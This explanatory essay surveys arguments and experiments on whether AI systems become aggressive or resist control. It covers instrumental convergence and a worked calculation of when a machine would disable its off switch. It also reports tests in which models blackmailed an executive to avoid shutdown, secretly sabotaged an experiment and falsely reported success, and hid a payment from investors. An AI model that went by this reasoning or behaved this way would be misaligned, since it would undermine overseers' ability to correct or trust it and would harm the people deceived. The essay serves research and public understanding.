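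A robot with the goal of playing good chess would have reason to avoid being turned off, since it can't play while it is off. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) explains that copies of the robot in different places would make the loss of any one less serious. The robot would also have reason to seek computing power, which would improve its play, and money, which could buy chess books and lessons. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", but he means only that they will be present unless someone counteracts them.

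Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, finds the word "drive" misleading. He points out that most people fill in their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. They do it because not doing so would cause trouble that gets in the way of other things they want.

The philosopher Bostrom develops the argument in two parts. The first, his orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, one that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be extremely intelligent and have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on an island.

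Pinker, LeCun and Zador likewise separate being intelligent from wanting something. Bostrom even expects an AI to be less like a human than an alien would be, because the alien would have evolved and might care about food, injury or its reputation. All four agree that AI need not have human drives, but Bostrom disagrees with the others about what an intelligent machine would do to achieve whatever goals it has.

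Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that certain intermediate goals would help agents achieve many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One is to keep existing, since an agent that survives can continue working towards its final goal. Another is to prevent anyone from changing that final goal. Bostrom thinks this may matter more than survival for software agents, because a copy with the same goal could take over if the original disappeared.

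On this view, intelligence matters because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it. Intelligence could therefore lead directly to aggression, regardless of where it came from. But Bostrom claims only that many agents would care "to some degree" about their own survival. They would turn to violence only if someone stood in their way and hurting that person seemed the best solution.

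Answering LeCun in the 2019 exchange, the AI researcher Stuart Russell proposed a simple mathematical model in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. However small the chance that the person will switch it off, the robot's best plan is to press the button. Russell stressed that the robot needs "no hatred, no desire for power" and no survival instinct.

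Zador asked why killing should be the best plan. He argued that a robot that attacked people would risk retaliation, and that one too powerful to fear retaliation could instead put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that killing is the best plan in the model as he defined it. He added that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent.

### Whether to disable the off switch

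Suppose a machine scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 for not finishing it. There is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. The machine can prevent this by disabling the switch, but doing so lowers its score by 0.05. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.8 × 1, or 0.80. If it disables the switch, its score is 1 − 0.05, or 0.95. A machine that chooses the option with the higher expected score will disable the switch.

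Neither number includes any value for rivalry or survival. If a second machine were ready to finish the task, leaving the switch alone would be worth 1, so the first machine would leave it alone even though it might not survive.

Disabling the switch is worthwhile whenever the chance of a switch-off, multiplied by the value of the task, exceeds the value lost by disabling it. If the task were worth 1 and the chance were only 4%, the machine would leave the switch alone, because the expected value of doing so is 0.96, compared with 0.95 for disabling it. If the task were worth 10, the machine would disable the switch at the same 4% chance, because the expected value would be 9.95 instead of 9.60.

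Changing the objective can reverse the choice. With the original chance of 20%, the results are:

| What the objective counts | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| The finished task only | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The finished task, minus 0.10 for resisting | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| The finished task, minus 0.20 for resisting | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| The finished task, but nothing if the machine resists | 0.80 | 0 |
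| The finished task, judged only over cases in which nobody switches the machine off | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Stopping when switched off, valued as highly as finishing | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| The finished task, but −1 for finishing when someone wanted to stop it | 0.80 | 0.55 |

A penalty for resisting works only if it exceeds 0.15, the advantage the machine gains by disabling the switch. Boudry's proposal to set the reward to zero for any resistance easily meets this condition, and so does his proposal that a goal should apply only while the machine is running.

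Making a switch-off worth as much as success also works here, but a machine with a difficult task might then do better by getting someone to switch it off. The last row is closest to Russell's approach, in which the machine is uncertain about what people want. An attempt to stop it is then evidence that finishing would be a mistake.

Russell is therefore right that a machine can resist without wanting to survive, and LeCun is right that a simple addition to the objective can prevent this. They disagree about whether people will reliably make the right addition.

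### Will people choose the right objective?

LeCun told Russell that building a superintelligent machine without such safeguards would be "unbelievably stupid", like building a car without brakes. He also pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. If problems appeared, engineers could add new terms to the objective. That would be easier than changing people, because laws and education can influence human behaviour only from outside.

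Russell answered that people already give machines the wrong objectives. He took Facebook as an example, because it had used a powerful system to choose content that would maximize clicks. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, had mentioned that the company later stopped doing this, which he took as evidence that people can correct objectives. But Facebook's software had no way to resist the correction. An agent that could resist might have a reason to, because it would be less likely to achieve its current goal if someone replaced that goal.

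In Popular Science, Pinker argues that the usual stories of machines with bad objectives are self-refuting, because a system brilliant enough to rewire people's brains would also understand what its makers had meant. He considers interpreting a speaker's intentions part of intelligence. But Pinker himself distinguishes thinking from wanting, and a machine could understand what people had meant and still pursue what they had rewarded.

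The table also makes the problem look easier than it is, because it assumes that someone writes the objective into the machine. In practice, engineers reward behaviour during training, and the system may learn something slightly different from what they intended. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Similarly, a rule that takes away the reward for resisting shutdown discourages only what the training process recognizes as resistance.

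Thorstad, a philosopher, nevertheless thinks such mistakes are far from enough to justify fears of a catastrophe. He separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

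Even if power would be useful to an agent, it doesn't follow that the agent would seek it, because agents can have several goals at once. Money would be useful to Thorstad, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The claim that a machine with the wrong goals would try to take over the world is much stronger. A machine that valued green tea slightly too highly would have the wrong goals, but it wouldn't take over the world to get more tea.

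Thorstad also considers a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). They aim to show that, in a certain sense, most reward functions (rules that assign rewards to outcomes) favour keeping options open, which a machine can't do once someone has shut it down. Thorstad doesn't think this establishes the third claim either.

His evidence that current systems would behave sensibly is weaker. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognize a monstrous plan when someone describes one, but not what an agent would do halfway through a long task when nobody is asking about morality.

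Thorstad's main objection still limits what the off-switch example shows. The example gives a machine a reason to disable one switch. The machine would have a reason to dominate humanity only if its task were so large or open-ended that people in general threatened the task, and if it cared very little about anything else.

### Too many possibilities to calculate

Heylighen objects to instrumental convergence because, unlike Pinker and Boudry, he denies that real intelligence can be separate from values. He argues that any intelligent system faces far more possibilities than it can examine, so it needs values to decide which ones deserve attention.

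He illustrates this with chess. If a player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are about 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word answers, too many for any computer to examine.

According to Heylighen, a machine whose only goal was to make paper clips would never finish eliminating every obstacle to production, because it would have to consider termites, sunspots, nesting birds and late deliveries as well as every human being. He argues that language models avoid this problem by learning from human writing which continuations are plausible, and that they learn human values in the process. A model asked to design a system that maximizes paper clip production would therefore never suggest using people as raw material.

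These numbers make a perfect plan impossible, but a machine doesn't need one to do harm. Chess programs beat grandmasters without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences. A machine can also deal with one obstacle without listing all the others, and in the off-switch example it has only two options to compare. People have good reason to want money even though they can't foresee everything they might do with it.

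Heylighen's argument is more convincing against the idea that a machine would exterminate humanity as a precaution. The consequences would be very hard to predict, and the machine might depend on people to run the power stations.

Learned values may well filter out absurd plans, but a plausible plan can still be wrong. In Heylighen's own example, a system trying to save a user's job might look for incriminating information to blackmail the user's boss. He expects guardrails (training to refuse unethical actions) to prevent obvious cases, though he admits that people can get around them. He comes close to conceding the main reply with this example, since the system would harm the boss only to help the user.

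### Resistance that depends on the task

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry calls the argument from instrumental convergence "weak and speculative". He explains why in his essay on HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Evolved animals have goals that last from one situation to the next, and they need to stay alive to achieve nearly all of them. A chess program's goal lasts for a single game, and a language model responds only when someone sends it a prompt. Boudry sees no reason why future systems should develop lasting goals like those of animals, since people can make every goal temporary and subject to further instructions.

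Much of this is advice about how to build AI systems, but companies may not follow it, and training may not produce the intended result. A temporary goal can also give a machine a reason to resist being switched off while the goal lasts. The coffee robot becomes harmless after it delivers the coffee, but someone may want to switch it off before then.

Boudry also discusses a simulation in which the language model Claude appeared to protect itself by blackmailing an executive who planned to replace it. He interprets the blackmail as the continuation of a contrived story. A reader of Human Progress then pointed him to an experiment in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time, despite explicit instructions not to. Boudry replied that the same models comply when the wording or set-up is different, so he thinks this looks like role-play rather than a stable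 drive to stay alive.

He may well be right that the models have no such drive, but Bostrom and Russell don't claim that a machine needs one to resist shutdown. If a machine resists only because shutdown would stop it from finishing a task, its resistance should vary with the task and the instructions. The same is true if it is role-playing, so researchers can't distinguish the two explanations by that variation alone. They could learn more by telling a model that another system will finish its work after the shutdown. If the model is protecting the task, it should resist less. Asking the model why it resisted may not help. Heylighen cites evidence that language models make up plausible explanations for their behaviour instead of reconstructing how it came about.

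The distinction may not matter much to the person harmed. Boudry himself says that role-play equivalent to deception is reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts.

### Machines that people build to attack

People can also build aggression into machines on purpose. The makers of a weapon that selects and attacks targets give it the aim of causing harm, so it doesn't need an inherited drive or an unexpected intermediate goal. Its attacks would count as proactive aggression, even if the machine felt nothing and its commanders stood to gain instead.

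In a 2015 essay, Pinker considers a malevolent genius who builds an army of robots to commit mass murder. He thinks this is unlikely, because the villain would need great technical skill and a team of loyal accomplices, and the plot would have to avoid detection, betrayal and bad luck. These obstacles are much smaller for a government, which can recruit engineers openly, pay them from taxes and test its weapons for years.

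In the exchange with LeCun and Russell, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio asked how anyone could guarantee that no person would use a dangerous system out of stupidity or greed for power, even if engineers learned to give AI systems safe objectives. People could misuse a system in this way even if it weren't superintelligent.

Robot weapons might also make people more willing to attack. In Wrangham's account of killing between groups, attackers strike when they can kill at little risk to themselves, and a government that sends machines risks equipment instead of soldiers. But its enemy might have similar machines, and cities and civilians on both sides would still be vulnerable, so wars wouldn't necessarily become more common.

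LeCun and Zador both suggested using specialized machines to stop other machines that went wrong. Zador imagined "protector robots" at least as well armed as the robots they guarded against, and Russell said this solution seemed "frankly terrifying". Bengio took Russell to mean that defensive robots could make matters worse, since they would already have weapons and might also have the wrong objectives. LeCun replied to Bengio that such systems would be more like police officers, with authority over machines but not people.

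The off-switch example also applies to weapons. If a robot gets 1 point for destroying a target, there is a 20% chance that its commanders will call it back, and ignoring that order loses it only 0.05 points, the robot scores higher by ignoring the order. LeCun and Zador expect robot armies to remain under human command, but that requires an objective that rewards obeying the order more than destroying the target.

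## Do language models take over aggression from human writing?

Language models learn from human writing, so they could pick up human aggression without ever having had a rival. In 2023 the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing told the philosopher Seth Lazar "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you", and said it could also hack, expose and ruin him. According to Fortune (2026), most people weren't very worried, because they knew the chatbot couldn't do any of this. AI agents can now do almost anything on a computer that a person can, so it matters more where such threats come from.

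### Learning to write a jealous colleague

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates what a language model has to learn with a story that a model completed. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself, so he writes a lukewarm reference that spoils her chances. To write this story, the model needs some representation of what both people want and of what an ambitious person may do to a former colleague. It needs similar knowledge to write feuds, interrogations and war speeches. A model with no information about anger or the love of power would predict human writing badly, and training would correct this.

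Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author who can write many characters, which they call personas. A crime novelist who understands how blackmailers think can write a convincing threat without being a blackmailer. Any capable language model can likewise imitate hostile people, and it may do so when the context calls for it. Only hostility by default, meaning threats in ordinary use when nothing in the conversation suggests them, would resemble an aggressive temperament. But an agent that becomes hostile on cue can also be dangerous, because an email it reads may contain the cue even if nobody meant to provoke hostility.

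Some of what models learn this way comes from stories about machines. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a private reasoning passage for the model Claude Opus 4, about not revealing its secret goal, and let the model continue. The model wrote that the goal was making paper clips. Paper clips are the stock example in accounts of AI takeover, and no human ancestor gained anything from them. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that the model's later training encouraged this goal.

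### Models that face replacement

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of tests in which language models worked as agents in fictional organisations. Misalignment here means acting against the intentions of the people in charge. In the best-known test, a model with access to email learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed the executive, which counts as proactive aggression. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes typical reasoning: the model's goal was to serve American interests, a shutdown would end its ability to do so, and the affair gave it leverage.

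LawAI, a legal research institute, describes another scenario, in which a model controlled a company's emergency alerts. In 65% of simulations, the model cancelled alerts despite having information that they would have saved a person's life.

The researchers built such scenarios to elicit misconduct, giving the models a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The rates therefore don't measure how often an agent would threaten somebody in an ordinary office.

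Newer Claude models do much better. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios, and Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios. Opus 4.5 also scored zero without being trained on similar scenarios, which is better evidence of a general change. Even then, a model trained on text written after the test became public may have learned about the test from that text.

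Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new failures in 2026 models. In one scenario, a model working at an AI company has objected to a planned experiment that would weaken an AI system's ability to report on itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. Ten other models never interfered secretly in 200 runs in total, but each interfered openly, without permission, in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs.

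Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures, because they deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenario more for some models than for others. Interfering with an experiment is disobedience, and it counts as aggression only if the aim is to harm or threaten someone.

At least one agent has attacked a real person in writing. Lynch and colleagues describe how an agent known as MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a programming library. When the person in charge rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

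### A goal or a familiar story?

LawAI interprets the tests as evidence of goal pursuit. It argues that as AI systems get better at pursuing goals strategically, they will by default use any strategy that might succeed, including crime.

Boudry thinks the blackmail merely continues a story. He cites the AI safety researcher Séb Krier, who points out that a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI will write like a rogue AI, just as it will declare undying love in a romance novel. In his replies to readers at Human Progress, Boudry says he would accept that a system had a genuine goal only if it planned far ahead, kept the same aims in different situations and acted consistently to preserve itself.

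One experiment favours the story explanation. Kutasov and colleagues varied the AI's name in a test about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, but much more often under randomly chosen names. Changing the name doesn't make sabotage more useful, so goal pursuit alone can't explain the difference. The model seems to have been playing a character, and its safety training had mostly improved the character called Claude.

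Another finding could fit either goal pursuit or imitation of fiction. The Jerusalem Post reports that models behaved more dangerously when they concluded that a situation was real rather than a test. This seems to favour goal pursuit, because models that were only playing along with a fiction might have behaved worse when they recognised one. But characters in thrillers also believe that their situation is real, so a model that was continuing a thriller could behave the same way. In the 2026 scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. There were too few runs to show a difference.

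The models' written reasons don't settle the question either. They often mention goals, but a model imitating a fictional villain would mention goals too. Gemini's interference looks planned. It reasoned that the team would restart the experiment if it cancelled the job openly, so it made a hidden change and reported success. It admitted the change only when a colleague asked directly. But the scenario had cast it as an experienced member of the team whose objections the project leader had overruled, which is a familiar beginning for a story about sabotage.

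Researchers could separate the explanations better by varying the drama and the incentive separately. They could keep the model's goal and its chance to protect it, but remove everything that resembles a thriller. If the model still resisted, goal pursuit would be a more likely explanation. They could also keep the thriller elements but make blackmail useless, for example by having another executive complete the shutdown whatever Kyle does. A model that blackmailed Kyle anyway would probably be following the story. To test for lasting goals, they could block a model's first attempt and see whether it tries another method in a later task with a different setting.

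The two explanations can both be true, because to write a ruthless character well, an author has to work out what would serve that character's aims. Marks and colleagues leave open whether a language model has any aims apart from those of the character it plays. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* accepts that models simulate characters and defends artificial tests on that basis, because these tests show how the assistant character behaves in a particular situation.

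### From bad code to hostile answers

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can make a model hostile even when the examples contain no hostility. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) called this emergent misalignment. As Marks and colleagues describe it, a language model that learned to answer simple programming requests with code containing security holes also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, although the two have no obvious connection.

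Marks and colleagues explain this by noting that a malicious person is more likely than a competent and honest one to put security holes into someone's program without being asked. Training on the bad code therefore makes the model more likely to act as a malicious character, and that character is hostile in other conversations too.

If this is right, the same code should have a different effect when the user asks for it. Other researchers changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, and the model no longer became broadly hostile. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who learns to bully if adults praise bullying, but learns to act if they praise the child's performance as a bully in a school play.

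Wang and colleagues (2025) found further evidence inside GPT-4o. In versions that had become hostile through fine-tuning, they identified a pattern of internal activity that they called a "toxic persona". The model misbehaved more when they strengthened this pattern and less when they suppressed it. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

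This is the most direct evidence that a language model can pick up hostility from human writing. The bad code contained no threats or plans for conquest, so the model must have learned about them elsewhere. The fine-tuning seems to have brought out a kind of character that the model had already learned.

### Adding and removing stories about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models from scratch on different text, using about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for each. One model was trained on ordinary text, and another on text from which the researchers had removed most material about AI. The remaining two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the total. For one of these models, the documents described AI systems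 that misbehaved, and for the other, they described AI systems that behaved well under pressure.

The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of short scenarios. In one, the model has to design its successor and can secretly make it loyal to its own values instead of its developers'. For 2,671 questions, the invented documents covered similar scenarios. For another 1,503 they did not, which tested whether the effect was more general. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

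| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

There were only two options, so choosing at random would score 50%. The documents about misbehaving AI therefore moved the model from slightly better than chance to about chance, and made no difference to the other questions. The documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, which extended to the other questions. Tice and colleagues point out that these documents often showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, whereas the model trained on almost no text about AI had no such examples.

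The lower rates after the removal suggest that ordinary writing about AI makes models behave worse. But the filter removed neutral and friendly text about AI as well as hostile stories, so the result doesn't show that the hostile stories caused the difference. The questions covered flattery and deception as well as attempts to gain power, so the percentages are not rates of aggression. The models were too small to work as agents, and the researchers trained each version only once.

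Kutasov and colleagues tried a similar method on larger models. They trained the models on stories about admirable AI characters and on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how Claude should behave. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes the blackmail mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and eager to preserve itself. That may be true, but the success of the new stories doesn't prove it, because a remedy can work without removing the original cause.

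### Why flattery may be more common

Marks and colleagues think that later training for helpfulness selects and refines one of the characters the model can already play. The training examples and the range of situations they cover therefore both affect which character appears.

When Anthropic trained Claude 4, most of its safety examples were ordinary chats in which the model used no tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this is largely why the blackmail occurred. In their view, the model was in an unfamiliar situation, with tools and a threat of shutdown, so it relied on what it had learned from earlier training text about how AI characters behave.

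Showing the model good behaviour was not very effective on its own. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs across three tests, and training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well. The AI itself was never under threat in that set, so the model had learned something more general than how to pass the tests.

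The effects of early training text can nevertheless survive later training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same assistant training and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model first trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. Surprisingly, the model trained on more text about misbehaving AI ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to train a model out of bad behaviour that it represents clearly. However, when they added documents about misbehaving AI only near the end of the early training, some of the harm lasted.

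Critics of the takeover scenario expect this kind of training to produce submissive machines more often than hostile ones. Boudry's *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* compares it to domesticating animals, in which people select for friendliness and obedience and sometimes end up with fawning animals. Companies retrain models that threaten people, but users may enjoy flattery and rate it highly.

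Submissive behaviour can also harm people. In another test by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 worked for a fictional company founder who had paid himself $35,000 while closing his business. The model sent investors figures that the company's lawyer had not approved, left the payment out of a reply to an investor and removed it from a file. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting. In other runs, the same model warned the investors against his wishes.

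Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* identifies a different common fault: models try to appear successful even at the expense of other aims. It doesn't present this as deliberate sabotage or a coherent hostile goal. The fault resembles flattery, since in both cases the model does what looks good to the person judging it.

### Inheritance without descent

Language models do pick up behaviour from people, but they learn it, as a child learns a language or a family feud, rather than inheriting it genetically. They also learn from apologies, peace treaties and books on ethics, and Heylighen expects them to absorb human values along with human knowledge. They therefore learn a wide range of possible characters, many of them kind. These include fictional machines as well as real people, so a hostile model isn't necessarily repeating a pattern that evolved in humans.

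Pinker's and LeCun's arguments about evolution don't rule out language models picking up aggression from human writing. But this doesn't show that intelligence leads to aggression, because the hostility comes from the text. Two equally capable models could differ greatly in hostility if they were trained on different stories or received different training afterwards.

People can change what a model takes from human writing much faster than they can change a genetic inheritance. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, documents amounting to about 1% of the training text greatly reduced misaligned choices, though scores on tests of general ability fell by a few percentage points. But the same documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, so later training on bad examples could still make the model hostile. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning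 to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Better stories may be no more effective against training that rewards attacks.

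## Do AI agents fight more when they compete, or when they are more capable?

Training that rewards attacks could make an agent aggressive regardless of any stories in its training data, and researchers have tested this on agents that were never trained on text. In those experiments, competition led to fighting only when the agents could gain from fighting. Later experiments with language models are harder to interpret because the models' behavior also reflects habits learned from human writing and from their training as assistants. Greater capability has not had a consistent effect on aggression in either kind of agent.

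### Apples, wolves and a beam

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, studied pairs of agents in two simple computer games (*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, 2017). In the first game, Gathering, two players move around a grid and pick up apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a set time. Players can also fire a beam in a straight line, and a player hit twice leaves the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself.

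The agents began with no knowledge of the game and learned by reinforcement learning. Each had a small neural network that received a picture of the nearby grid and estimated how many points would follow from each of eight possible actions. The agent usually took the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes acted at random to try something new. It then corrected its estimates using this rule:

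new estimate = old estimate + α × (points just earned + γ × best estimate for the next position − old estimate)

Here α sets the size of the correction and γ sets the weight given to later points. With γ at its usual value of 0.99, an apple 100 steps in the future was worth about 37% of an apple now. Each agent learned separately and treated the other as part of its surroundings.

After 40 million steps of training, Leibo and colleagues measured how often the agents fired while both were in the game. The agents fired more when apples grew back slowly and when a hit kept the rival out of the game for longer.

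Suppose, for example, that an apple appears every 5 steps and two players share the crop equally, so each gets one every 10 steps. If aiming and firing takes 10 steps, the attacker misses one apple. If the attack keeps the rival away for 50 steps, the attacker picks 10 apples in that time instead of 5, for a net gain of 4 after subtracting the missed apple. If the rival returns after 5 steps, the attacker gains only half an apple, for a net loss of half. If apples grow back faster than one player can pick them, the attacker gains nothing by removing the rival.

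In the hawk-dove game, fighting becomes rarer when losing does more harm, but agents in Gathering attacked more when a removed agent stayed out of the game for longer, because the other agent had the apples to itself during that time. Even when both agents attacked, they tended to take turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while an agent that never fired at an aggressive rival had none.

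Firing the beam counts as proactive aggression because training reinforced it for driving a rival away. The designers supplied only apples and a beam, with no instruction to attack, and the agents had no evolutionary past and no human text to imitate. This is good evidence that competition over scarce resources can make a machine aggressive if it can attack and gains by doing so.

### Larger networks

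In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain distance earns points, and each earns more if both are there. The agents hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when that distance was greater. Sometimes the wolves met before hunting, and sometimes one found the prey and waited for the other.

Leibo and colleagues also trained agents with networks of two sizes, and suggest that network size can stand for cognitive capacity. The agents with larger networks attacked more in Gathering but cooperated more in Wolfpack.

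The larger networks behaved differently in the two games because the harder skill was different in each. In Gathering, an agent can pick apples while almost ignoring the other player, but to hit a moving rival it has to follow the rival's position, turn and fire in time. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter only needs to follow the prey, while a joint hunter also has to keep track of its partner. The larger networks were better at learning the more complicated behaviour, which was attacking in Gathering and working together in Wolfpack. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* also concludes that a greater capacity for complex strategies can lead to more or less cooperation, depending on the situation.

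Working together in Wolfpack also means attacking a third player, the prey. The larger networks may therefore have made agents better at attacking in both games, alone in one and as a pair in the other. The wolves didn't attack each other, which would have gained them nothing.

Two other kinds of ability had opposite effects in Gathering. Agents that gave more weight to future points attacked more, because the benefit of removing a rival comes later, but even they did not learn to attack when apples were very plentiful. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience attacked less. Leibo and colleagues think the extra experience helped agents avoid the beam more than it helped them aim it.

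These networks were tiny by today's standards, usually with two layers of 32 units, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but it started a line of research. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues gave agents a dislike of unequal rewards and found that they cooperated better in games of this kind. An agent's behaviour therefore depends on what its designers make it value as well as on how scarce the apples are. Researchers still use such games, and *SocialJax* (2025) provides a suite of them for testing new agents.

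### Language models that think before they share

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. They do better than ordinary models at mathematics and planning, so comparing the two is one way to test whether capability affects how a model treats others.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used a four-player public goods game. Each player has 100 points and either keeps them or contributes them to a shared project, which doubles all contributions and divides the total equally among all four players. If everyone contributes, each player ends with 200 points, and if nobody does, each ends with 100. But a player gets back only 50 of the 100 points it contributes, so it does better by keeping them whatever the others do.

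The ordinary model GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials. When Li and Shirado made it write out 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed in 33%. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut its contributions by more than half.

The comparison uses the same model throughout, which makes it more convincing than a comparison between different models. But the reasoning steps weren't neutral. GPT-4o generated them itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", which gave the model a goal as well as more time to think.

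Li and Shirado then compared ordinary and reasoning models from four companies, with 100 trials of each game. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player either keeps 100 points or gives them to a partner, who receives double. The models cooperated at these rates:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 100% |
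| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (reasoning) | 96% | 93% |

The reasoning model cooperated less in every pair, but the size of the difference varied widely. Claude cooperated almost as much with reasoning as without it, and DeepSeek-V3 seldom cooperated even without reasoning. So a model can reason at length and still cooperate, or be selfish without reasoning.

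When the game was repeated, groups of more selfish models earned fewer points. After ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o models had earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 models had earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by exploiting them, but the more o1 models a group contained, the less it earned overall. By contrast, people with higher intelligence test scores learned to cooperate more in the repeated games described earlier. The comparison with people isn't quite fair, since Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain.

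### Free-riders and punishers

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game with seven copies of the same model. In each of 15 rounds, each copy received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. Contributions grew by 60% before being shared out. The copies also chose between two groups. In one, members could spend a token to give another member one token or to take three away.

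Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people did in the experiment the game was based on. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. It gave five tokens or fewer 69% of the time, while none of the four ordinary models ever gave that few. The pattern persisted when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the rules and wording for these two models.

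Another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed an average of 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. This is only weak evidence that more reasoning makes a model contribute more, because the researchers ran the high setting only once and about 30% of contributions in that run were very small. But it doesn't support the idea that more reasoning always makes a model more selfish.

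Keeping one's points only withholds help, so it isn't aggression. Punishment does harm another player, and the two studies disagree on how reasoning affects it. In one of Li and Shirado's games, a model sees one player take points from another and can give up some of its own points to penalise the taker. GPT-4o did so 98% of the time, and the reasoning model o1 did so 59% of the time. Gemini's reasoning model also punished less than its non-reasoning one, while the results for DeepSeek and Claude varied from game to game. In the game used by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, o3-mini relied more on punishment, relative to rewards, as its reasoning effort rose. Even then it punished less often than it rewarded, whereas people had punished 1.66 times for every reward.

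Li and Shirado conclude that o1 had stopped doing things that lost it points, rather than making "explicitly offensive decisions". Some of those things, such as penalising a thief, harmed someone, so the reasoning model was less aggressive than GPT-4o as well as less generous.

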